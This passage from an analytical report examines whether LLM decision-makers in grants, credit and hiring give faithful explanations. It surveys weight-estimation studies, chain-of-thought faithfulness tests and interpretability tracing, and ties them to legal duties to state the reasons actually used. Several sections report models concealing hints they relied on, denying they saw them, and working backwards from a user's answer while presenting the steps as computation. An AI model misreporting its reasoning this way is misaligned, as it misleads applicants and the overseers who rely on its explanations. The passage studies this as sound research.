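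The 61.0% match rate is out of a possible maximum of about 80%, because the driver always favours the option that the regression predicts. If the model chose the other option and named one of its real advantages, that attribute could not be the driver. Among the choices that the regression predicted correctly, the named attribute was the driver in about three-quarters (61.0 / 80.4 = 76%). Guessing would also do fairly well, because the chosen option often had only one or two advantages. If the three ratings were equally common, a model that named one of those advantages at random would name the driver roughly 60% of the time. The reports were therefore better than guesses, but by less than one would assume from the raw percentages.

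Many mismatches occurred in close cases. In the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were most nearly equal, the attribute the model named was not the one that contributed most to its choice 42.0% of the time. In the quarter where one attribute most clearly dominated, this happened 11.0% of the time. Errors in these clear cases are harder to excuse than a letter to an applicant that names the plan when plan and need mattered almost equally.

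Freedman and Toni also used a separate prompt that asked for a score between 0 and 1 for how decisive each attribute was, without asking for a choice. The attribute with the highest score was the driver 61.3% of the time, about the same as before. Its answers were more repeatable, however. When the researchers reordered the options and attributes or reran the prompt unchanged, two answers to the same problem agreed on the attribute 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% when the model named the attribute along with its choice. Repeatable answers about which attribute mattered most are therefore poor evidence that the answers are right.

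The models rarely gave absurd reasons. In two versions of the drug problems, the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, and the attributes drove the choice in only 1.1% to 1.6%. Incorrect stated reasons will therefore usually sound sensible, so a reader can't identify them by looking for absurdity.

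When the named attribute and the driver differ, the regression might be wrong rather than the model. Freedman and Toni checked this by occlusion, hiding part of the input to see whether the output changes. They collected 314 mismatches from three settings and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the attribute to "medium" for both options, which removes the difference but keeps the row, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. The regression was usually the better guide to what mattered, but the named attribute often mattered too, so many of the models' answers were incomplete rather than made up.

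### Costs reported by medical models

Numerical reports from untrained models can be less accurate. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues asked models to rate how bad it was to miss an illness, to diagnose one wrongly and to defer the decision. They combined these weights with each model's own estimate of the probability of illness, worked out which decision was least bad, and compared it with the decision the model had made. They then did the same with weights fitted to the model's decisions. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched.

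| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 |

Picking at random among the three possible decisions would match a third of the time, and GPT-5's stated costs with minimal reasoning matched less often than that. The models generally exaggerated how much worse it was to miss an illness than to diagnose one wrongly. Asking about the costs for a particular patient raised the match rate for two models and lowered it for DeepSeek-R1, from 41.2% to 32.4%.

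The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero easily explains this but reveals little about how they weigh the two kinds of mistake. Even allowing for these objections, stated costs that matched only a quarter of the decisions are a poor fit. But the objections do make Llama's gap of less than seven points too small to interpret.

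### Credit decisions and foreign workers

Misreported weights have legal consequences when a criterion is a protected characteristic, such as sex or nationality. Weller and Barkett estimated the weights of five models on 1,000 historical German credit applications, each with 20 facts about the applicant. They measured each fact's importance as its share of the fitted coefficients. In the lender's past decisions, sex and marital status had a share of 0.16 and foreign-worker status 0.13, about as much as housing or length of employment. The models' average shares were lower, at 0.08 and 0.11.

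In Claude Haiku 4.5, the share for foreign-worker status fell from 0.15 to 0.03 when the prompt described the lender's weighting, although the lender had given this fact more weight. The shares for other facts moved towards the lender's policy. For example, the models' average share for the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35.

The models also labelled the importance of each fact in each case, and Claude labelled foreign-worker status "high" in 56.8% of cases. A compliance officer relying on those labels would conclude that nationality was often a major factor in the model's decisions, but in the regression it was a modest factor before the prompt change and a negligible one afterwards.

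This is a useful warning, but the measurement is loose. It compares a label for one applicant with a coefficient averaged over hundreds, which are different quantities, and a share of 0.15 among 20 facts is not small. In real loan files, if nearly all applicants have the same status, the regression also has few cases from which to estimate that status's weight. The models were also poor at the task itself, agreeing with the recorded credit ratings only 44% to 54% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%.

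Even so, their decisions were highly regular. For every model, there was a more than 90% chance that the fitted formula would rate a randomly chosen approved application higher than a randomly chosen refused one. A regression can accurately describe bad decisions, so a close fit doesn't show that the decisions are good.

### A hiring experiment with every combination

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid the problems of historical files. The researchers work at Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. They listed realistic values for each feature of a freelancer's profile, such as skills, experience, daily rate and customer ratings, and generated every combination. This full factorial design guarantees that no feature is correlated with another. They matched the 10,800 resulting profiles with 16 project descriptions, and Gemini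 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, gave each of the 172,800 pairs a score out of 10, three times.

The largest penalty, 2.25 points, was for having too little experience. A freelancer with no reputation on the platform lost 1.2 points, and one with unsuitable skills lost 0.7. A name that sounded female or Arabic had an average effect of 0.002 points or less.

A simple list of weights can mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each rate and found that the model scored freelancers 0.3 to 0.6 points lower if they charged either more or less than the client's target rate. If the researchers had fitted one straight line, the penalties on either side could have cancelled out, making the rate seem unimportant. A grant model might likewise mark down both very large and very small requests.

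The near-zero averages for names also hid small differences. The penalty for too little experience was 0.07 points smaller for a freelancer with an Arabic name than for a man with a European name, while the penalty for having no reputation on the platform was 0.07 points larger. A single weight per criterion can't express a rule that varies by group. These differences are tiny compared with the main penalties, but an average of zero would also have hidden much larger ones.

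Gemini was not asked to state its weights in the experiment, so there is no evidence about whether it would have reported them correctly. The experiment does provide the weights Gemini used, which are harder to obtain than the weights it states. An organisation could run the same design and then ask the model for its weights in separate conversations, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

### What a fitted formula can miss

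A fitted formula summarises behaviour, and different processes can produce similar behaviour. Suppose a model always picks the applicant with the better plan and considers need only when the plans are equal. A regression on pairs with small differences would assign a large coefficient to plan and a smaller one to need, and would predict most choices correctly. It would also predict that a ten-point advantage on need could make up for a one-point deficit on plan, which would never happen. The tester would discover this error only by including pairs with such extreme differences.

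Researchers met the same problem with human experts. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic had two stockbrokers rate companies' growth prospects using 11 factors. Both showed substantial "configural" processing, in which the effect of one factor depends on the values of others, so no fixed weight can describe that effect. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the plan for a study of doctors' treatment decisions, uses a linear formula to predict judgements but acknowledges that the formula may not show what the doctor was thinking.

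A tester can look for effects that a weighted sum misses by comparing it with a more flexible model. In the hiring experiment, the weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores, and a random forest, which can pick up interactions between features, explained 93%. The weighted sum was therefore a good summary of those scores. It would not be a good summary of a scheme where one exception cancels another, and a tester should estimate weights only for the half of such a scheme that assigns scores.

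Correlated criteria make the estimates less precise. If an organisation used last year's applications instead of invented ones, founders with strong plans might also score well on local benefit. With a correlation of 0.9 between two criteria, the tester needs about five times as many decisions to estimate either weight as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. A criterion missing from the formula is a more serious problem, because its effect is added to the weights of the criteria it is correlated with. If the model rewards confident prose, and confident writers tend to have better plans, the estimated weight for the plan will include some of the effect of the prose. Collecting more decisions doesn't correct this, but inventing applications in which these features vary independently does. Some of those applications will describe applicants who would hardly ever exist, and the model may treat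 them oddly.

Revealed weights also depend on the prompt. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank freelancers side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, skills and demographic features counted for more. A grant scheme that scores each application separately should therefore test the model on separate applications. Pairwise comparisons simplify the arithmetic, but the weights they reveal may differ from those the model uses when it scores applications one at a time.

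A forced choice can even make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which examines how the form of a question affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences, let models answer moral dilemmas with "equal" or "depends" instead of choosing one of two actions. It counted those answers separately and ranked the models' values using only the cases where they chose an action. In a test of the grant model, a high rate of "equal" would mean that the weights describe only some of the cases.

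Despite these limits, revealed weights are real properties of a model's behaviour. Cao and colleagues found that each LLM judge they studied had stable weights, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. An organisation that switches models should therefore expect the weights to change, even if the prompt and the stated weights stay the same.

### How well people report their own weights

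Human assessors can't always report their weights accurately either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), citing Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) and Reilly and Doherty (1992), describes people's insight into their own weights as real but partial, and as dependent on how researchers measure it. A poor match between stated and measured weights can mean that the assessor lacks insight, decides inconsistently, or had in mind something other than what the researcher measured. For example, an assessor who says that need matters most may be thinking of local unemployment, while the researcher measures need by the founder's lack of savings.

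The same alternatives apply to LLMs. Plunkett and colleagues avoided the mismatch in meaning by using attributes with plain numerical values, such as floor area. An organisation that compares stated and revealed weights for "viability" cannot be as sure that both refer to the same thing.

More recent work has found people's reports of their weights to be more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study, between the weights people reported and the weights that best fitted their choices. A sample of decision scientists had predicted much lower accuracy. Between a third and a half of the participants also correctly described their whole method of choosing, including any shortcuts.

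These figures overlap with those of GPT-4o after its training on accurate reports, but the comparison is rough. The human figures average a separate correlation for each person, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled the attributes of 100 characters. People were also reporting on choices they had just made, while the models had no access to their own choices.

The grant scheme's model is best compared with the scheme's own assessors. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest showing human recruiters the same invented profiles and using their answers to recommend real freelancers to them, which gives the recruiters a reason to answer carefully. The grant organisation could have its assessors and the model judge the same thousand pairs. If the assessors' revealed weight for need were 0.35, the model's 0.30 would be a small change from current practice, and the published figure of 0.5 would have been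 wrong for years.

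## Written reasoning as an explanation, and the reasons the law requires

Weights describe how a model treats applicants in general, but a refusal letter has to explain one decision. A rules engine's derivation trace can do this because it records the computation. An LLM can write an equally orderly explanation, such as "The plan gives no evidence of demand, so the total falls short of 6.0", that doesn't record how it reached the verdict.

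If the model wrote that sentence before the verdict, the sentence may have caused the refusal, or the model may already have been set to refuse once it had processed the application. If the model wrote the verdict first, the sentence came too late to cause it. The applicant would get the same letter in each case. To tell these cases apart, researchers change the reasoning or the prompt and check whether the answer changes.

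### Changing the written steps

Written steps matter most when a model needs them to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the text serves as the model's memory for intermediate results, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through it. The grant scheme doesn't require such a chain, since eligibility depends on four conditions and the total has three terms. GPT-5.4 got nearly all of Simpson and colleagues' harder insurance cases right without extended reasoning, so a leading model may be able to decide an application like the award holder's before it writes any explanation.

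In 2023 Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then let the model finish. With the grant model, a tester could change "5.8 is below 6.0" to "6.3 is above 6.0". If the model still refused the grant, the written comparison did not produce the refusal.

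Lanham and colleagues found that by this measure faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions what the measure captures. A model that can solve a problem unaided will give the same answer even if someone has tampered with its steps. An unchanged answer may therefore be a sign of ability, but it still means that the steps don't explain the answer.

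More recent work supports this reading. According to the overview in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but it can also be "performative", where the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the written steps carried more of the computation on more demanding problems and in models trained for reasoning, while larger models without that training bypassed the steps. Most eligibility decisions are easy for a strong model, so the written steps are least likely to have produced the answer in these cases.

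### Planting a hint

A different test checks whether the reasoning leaves out something that mattered. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the tester checks whether the reasoning admits this:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

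In the grant scheme, the hint might be a bank clerk's stray note in the file that reads "I would turn this one down". The tester should use applicants far above or below the funding cutoff, because chance rarely changes the decision for them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. In some prompts they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)", and in others the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias, while the rest gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

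Those models had no training in extended reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two models that did have such training, using six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* puts the rate at "well under 20%", which is too low for the averages, though many individual combinations of model and hint were below 20%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

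Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in 445 logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may mention a hint that conflicts with its own working but not one that agrees with it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing a hint, writing "I don't see any hints in this question", and then used it.

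These rates don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are false, because prompts rarely contain planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. One sign was a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, with a different argument each time. This happened in 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and in 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Although the same Claude model rarely contradicted itself, its reasoning in the planted-hint tests left out three-quarters of the hints it used.

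*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an incomplete explanation is not necessarily an unfaithful one. No short text can list everything that affected an answer, and the steps a model does write down may have played a real part. This is a fair criticism of using the disclosure rate as a general measure of faithfulness. It is less relevant to a refusal letter, because an applicant who reads only about weaknesses in the plan will spend the next year improving the plan, even if the clerk's note caused the refusal.

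Anyone choosing a model in late 2026 will find little comparable information on how faithful each model's written reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different measures and reporting formats, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically. Comparable figures are possible, since outside researchers have run the same evaluation on 18 leading models.

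### How Claude adds 36 and 59

All these experiments infer the model's reasoning from its output. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a criticism by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that such tests measure the consistency of outputs and not what happens inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the inside of a model directly. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a simplified copy made of "features", patterns of activity that a person can often interpret. They traced which features increased the activity of others on the way to an answer, then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check whether the answer changed as predicted.

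Researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the total was somewhere in the low nineties. A second group, working in parallel, used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. Together these gave 95 without carrying a 1. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write the 5 and carry the 1.

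The answer was right and the explanation described a valid method, so checking the arithmetic could not have revealed that Claude had used a different one. The mismatch probably arose because Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to do addition separately, by whatever internal method gave correct answers. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of refusal letters might write a good one without having decided the case the way the letter describes.

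Another of their examples is closer to a grant decision. The researchers gave Claude a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by five, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't easily compute such a cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that fitted. A grant model could likewise choose criterion scores to fit a consultant's covering letter that called the project "clearly fundable".

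Tracing can sometimes confirm a chain of steps too. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". In principle, someone could look for a feature that represents "the age exception has lapsed", switch it off, and see whether a refused founder becomes eligible.

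Tracing is still a long way from explaining a decision based on several criteria. The researchers found their traces satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. Their method also didn't explain why the model attends to one part of the text and not another, which matters when an award on page nine should override a short trading record on page one. A trace covers a single prompt, so it can't show how much weight the model gives to need in general. Only the developer could trace a hosted model, because customers have no access to its internal activity.

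### Regulation B: the factors actually considered

Several laws already require reasons for automated decisions, though none was written for business grants. Applying them to the grant applicant's case as if they governed it shows what reasons each design could supply.

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending. The rule requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons when they refuse credit, according to the text quoted by a member of a bankers' forum in *reg b adverse action*. Lenders can't just cite their internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, adds in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

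The letter therefore couldn't just state that 5.8 is below 6.0. Under the comment, a lender can pick the principal reasons in several ways. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 6.4 on need, 6.2 on plan and 5.4 on local benefit, for a total of 6.14. In weighted points, the award holder is 0.3 × (6.2 − 5) = 0.36 behind on plan and 0.2 × (5.4 − 4) = 0.28 behind on local benefit, and is ahead on need. If an applicant instead fails an automatic condition, the lender must disclose it.

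| Refused applicant | Stage failed | Reasons for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| no award, 12 months, founder 41, request 30,000 | eligibility | length of trading |
| no award, 12 months, founder 27, request 60,000 | eligibility | length of trading; amount requested |
| award, 12 months, founder 27, request 60,000 | scoring | business plan; local benefit |

The engine has all this in its records. An LLM-only design can write any of these letters too, but the organisation can't tell from the letter whether it is true. If the model overlooked the award and refused because of the 12 months, a letter citing the trading record would be accurate, and the applicant could reply with proof of the award. If the letter cited the business plan instead, it would look correct and match the engine's letter, but it would be false and would hide the mistake.

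The CFPB does not allow a lender that uses a scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason, so an incomplete explanation can break the rule even if everything in it is true. A lender also doesn't comply by ticking the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the factor it used, according to a copy of Regulation B on CustomsMobile that was last checked for updates in August 2026. An organisation that gave its LLM a checklist of reasons and asked it to choose the best match would risk making this mistake.

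The rule does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a lender could give "local benefit" as a reason without explaining why the score was 4. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed. The comment has no separate category for an LLM that reads a file and returns a verdict, but the accuracy requirement applies to creditors whatever system they use.

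### C-203/22: the procedure and principles actually applied

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced a false explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent showed her credit standing as very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

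The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The court read this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. The agency had to explain how the actual profiling had produced a different result from the one it had sent her. A company must provide an explanation even if the processing is complex. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

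The court also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible enough disclosure. A raw derivation trace could therefore fail the test, even though it is completely faithful. Someone would have to turn it into a few plain sentences.

For profiling, the court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The engine can calculate this exactly. The award holder needed another 0.4 points on need, 0.67 on plan or 1 on local benefit. In the LLM-only design, the organisation can edit the application and run the model again, which is better evidence than the model's own explanation because it tests what the model does. But with the one-point noise assumed earlier for each score, raising the correct plan score from 5 to 6 would raise the chance of a grant from 37% to only about 56%.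 A letter stating that the better plan would have succeeded would be wrong almost half the time, and a single rerun would not reveal this.

The organisation would also have to decide what to edit. Changing a request from 60,000 to 50,000 is easy, but there are many ways to make a plan more convincing, some of which would also make the prose more confident.

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the grant scheme might fall outside it if human assessors score the plan. The right would apply if an LLM replaced both the rules engine and the assessors and no person was involved. That change could create a duty to explain decisions while making them harder to explain.

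### Article 86: a right with an uncertain start

The EU's AI Act separately gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements (*Article 86*, AI Act Service Desk, European Commission). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be one of the high-risk kinds listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits or a person's creditworthiness, but a system that assesses applications for new business grants may fall into neither category.

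The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions, concludes that the article matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Its main use may therefore be where a person makes the final decision based on an AI system's output. Recital 171 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*) describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on that output.

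When people can start to use it is unclear. In July 2026 the EU amended the act and postponed many of its duties. As European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, standards and national authorities were not ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not move. These are the dates that affect Article 86:

| Date | Change |
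|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | the amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | the act applies in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | the classification rules and main duties apply to Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2030 | deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amending text, available as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Article 86, but it postpones the section that defines high-risk systems, the only systems Article 86 covers. On one reading, the right has existed since August 2026 because Annex III already lists the high-risk uses. On another, no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can invoke the right before then. An agency that puts a system into service before that date may have even longer to comply, because the act then applies only after a significant change to the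 system's design or, for public authorities, by August 2030.

If Article 86 covered the grant, an LLM-only design could easily meet the first half of the requirement, explaining the system's role, since that role was to make the decision. Explaining the "main elements" of the decision raises the problem of faithfulness again. Unlike the CFPB's comment and the Court's ruling, the article doesn't contain the word "actually", so a lenient reader might accept any accurate account of the applicant's strengths and weaknesses. That would be hard to reconcile with Recital 171, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, because applicants can't effectively challenge a decision if they have been told the wrong grounds.

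The article might not apply to the rules engine at all, because recital 12 of the act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. But the 2026 amendments list "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI system for certification purposes, so it isn't clear which rule-based systems are excluded.

### Officials also explain themselves afterwards

Defenders of LLMs can reply that human officials don't meet these standards either. An official may form an impression of an applicant in the first minute and then find reasons that fit the policy. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described what amounts to a hint experiment on people. Shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason,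 and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

The reply is strong where a person would otherwise make the whole judgement. It is much weaker for the eligibility rules and the weighted sum, where the LLM replaces an engine whose reasons are exact. It still applies to the criterion scores, because the assessor who gave the award holder a 4 for local benefit may not know why it wasn't a 5.

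Reasons written after a decision also have value, largely because they give an appeal body something to check. If the stated ground is that the plan has no evidence of demand, a reviewer can check the plan, whatever the assessor was thinking. An LLM's letter can serve this purpose equally well if the organisation reverses the refusal when the stated ground is wrong. But this protects only against bad reasons that appear in the letter. If the founder's accent or name influenced the assessor, or a clerk's note influenced the model, checking the plan will not reveal that influence.

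A hidden influence is easier to detect in a model than in a person. An assessor who has seen an application can't judge it again as if for the first time, but a model can process it a hundred times with the note and a hundred times without. The same influence could also do more damage in a model, because one model might apply it to all 20,000 applicants, while a team of assessors would have different blind spots. An organisation that uses an LLM's reasons in its letters could therefore test a sample of the letters by correcting the weakness named in each and running the application again. If the model still refuses applicants whom the correction should have put well above the line, the letters are giving the wrong reasons.

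## Dividing the work between the model and the rules

An organisation that can't rely on its LLM's stated reasons can return the decision to a rules engine and keep the LLM for work that rules do badly. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe thirteen ways to combine the two. The grant scheme can illustrate four of them:

| Design | The LLM | The rules | A person |
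|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | turns the application into typed facts | decide | checks doubtful facts |
| Drafting | writes candidate rules from the policy | decide, once adopted | tests and adopts each rule |
| Proposal | proposes a decision | accept it, or refuse it with a reason | takes over after repeated refusals |
| Handing on | assesses cases the rules leave open | decide the clear cases | decides the others |

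These designs separate two kinds of error that an LLM-only design mixes together. An extraction error is a wrong fact about one applicant, which someone can find by checking it against its source document. A specification error is a faulty rule, which affects everyone it covers even though each of their files looks correct.

Handschuh and his colleagues at the University of St. Gallen built FrameX, the rules engine on which they tested several of the designs. They settled the designs and the criteria for success before the main runs. However, most of the tests used invented questionnaires and one family of LLMs.

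### The model extracts facts and the rules decide

Suppose the award holder sends a covering letter, a business plan and a scanned award certificate. In FrameX, a rule calls the LLM to read each document. For each fact, the LLM returns a row containing the value and a supporting quotation. A program checks that the quotation appears in the document, and another rule checks that this kind of document can establish the fact. For example, a covering letter can establish the amount requested, but only a certificate can prove the award. G1 to G8 receive the facts that pass both checks, and the derivation trace can now end in a quotation from the document.

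The rules are the same as before, so any new errors are extraction errors. The quotation check catches invented facts but not misread ones. If a letter says "we registered in January and made our first sale in June", the LLM can copy the sentence exactly and still count from the wrong month.

An overlooked document is easier to handle. FrameX treats a missing fact as unknown unless the designer has declared the record complete. If the LLM overlooks the certificate, the system can ask whether the applicant has an award, whereas an engine that relies on the closed-world assumption would refuse the application.

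Small error rates add up when a decision depends on several facts. If the LLM got each of the four eligibility facts wrong 2% of the time, independently, 7.8% of applications would contain at least one wrong fact. With 14 facts, as in Simpson and colleagues' insurance cases, 25% would. Many of these errors would not change the decision, because most applicants are far from a threshold.

A strict check can also reject correct facts. When Handschuh and colleagues used an open model with 8 billion parameters, extraction was 45% accurate with the quotation rule and 60% without the hybrid. An organisation should therefore measure how well its model can quote before requiring exact quotation.

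### Extraction plus an engine on LegalBench

The largest test of this design covers 949 cases from nine LegalBench tasks. Simpson and colleagues' software drafted rules for each task from its published description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then turned each case into typed facts, and the engine applied the rules. Three LLMs also answered the questions directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

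| System | All 949 cases | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction plus engine | 94.8 | 97.0 | 94.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 92.6 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.8 | 75.8 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 62.7 | 89.9 | 59.5 |

The researchers chose three tasks because their rules combine several parts, which suits an engine. On one of these, about a clause in loan contracts, Sonnet got 16 of 27 cases right alone and all 27 with the engine. The randomly chosen tasks mostly required a single judgement, such as whether a clause limits a company's right to sue. On those, the lead over the two Claude models was about one point, which could be chance.

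Most of GPT-5.4's deficit came from the prompt's format. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions about promises not to sue. When the researchers removed the examples, its score on the 154 cases held back for testing rose from 83 to 143. The engine scored 150, so its lead shrank from 43.5 percentage points to 4.5.

Dividing the work may not fully explain even the lead on the chosen tasks. The researchers refined their guidance for those tasks with all the test cases available, and only later set half aside. For the random tasks, they refined it on a separate half of the cases. The LLMs working alone mostly got the benchmark's standard prompts, without comparable tuning.

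The gain also depended on the model. On the full set of 94 questions about hearsay evidence, the engine raised Sonnet's accuracy from 76.6% to 90.4%, but Opus 4.7's only from 83.0% to 86.2%. Similarly, when Cochrane's map replaced the models' verdicts, it helped weaker models most.

Extraction plus engine made 49 errors, 46 of them on the random tasks. The rules had almost nothing to combine in those tasks, so the answer was essentially the LLM's reading of the text, and a better engine would not have helped.

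### FrameX in conversations and contracts

Facts can also come from a conversation. In FrameX's version, the rules choose the next question, an LLM phrases it, the applicant answers, and a second LLM call judges whether the answer meets one criterion. The rules then determine whether to ask again, move on or stop. For the grant scheme, the question about a national award could come first, because a "yes" makes the questions about trading and age unnecessary.

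The judging call returns "answered", "not answered" or "unclear". Handschuh and colleagues advise against using "yes" and "no" as labels because these can be mistaken for the content of the answer. For example, an applicant who says "no, I have no award" has answered the question, so the label would be "yes" even though the applicant said "no".

The main experiment used invented intake questionnaires of 4 to 96 questions and compared the hybrid with an LLM that applied the same rules itself during the conversation. The hybrid reached the right decision in all 770 of its runs. The table includes this experiment and four others.

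| Test | Hybrid | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intake, up to 48 questions | 60 of 60 at each length | at least 58 of 60 at each length |
| Intake, 64 questions | no errors | 39 of 60 |
| Intake, 96 questions | no errors | 31 of 60 |
| Intake, reasoning switched off | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Telephone triage, first version | 243 of 280 | 274 of 280 |
| Telephone triage, after a correction | 278 of 280 | not repeated in the report |
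| Questions about 100 agreements | 10 of 10 | 0 of 6 complete lists |
| Review of five clear documents | accuracy not given | 12 of 12 |

The LLM's accuracy fell sharply somewhere between 48 and 64 questions, and the researchers classed 45 of its 50 errors at the two greatest lengths as unsafe. The grant scheme has only seven inputs, far below the point where the hybrid had an advantage. A long disability assessment might exceed that point, but the exact threshold comes from artificial questionnaires and could be quite different for a real one. For the same reason, 770 correct runs on related questionnaires are weaker evidence of the error rate than 770 separate applicants would be.

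The hybrid also worked with weaker models. The researchers ran six models on their own machines, and one with 9 billion parameters was good enough for single decisions within the hybrid. None of the six, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, met the researchers' standard when it applied the rules by itself. This matters to an agency that has to run models on its own machines because it can't send applicants' data to an outside supplier.

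In the triage test, the LLM alone did better than the hybrid at first. The hybrid's errors all had one cause in the judging step, which the researchers found by reading the verdicts and reasons recorded there. After one correction, the hybrid did about as well as the LLM alone. The corrected hybrid's score of 278 overstates its accuracy because the researchers had studied its errors on the callers in that test, but it also got 199 of 200 right with new callers.

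The rules had a different advantage in the agreements test, where each question covered a portfolio of 376 documents. The LLM alone handled single decisions and four-step chains correctly, but at low reasoning effort it never produced a complete list. The rules could list every match once the facts were in a database. The same approach would help a grant scheme find every past applicant who would have benefited from a policy change.

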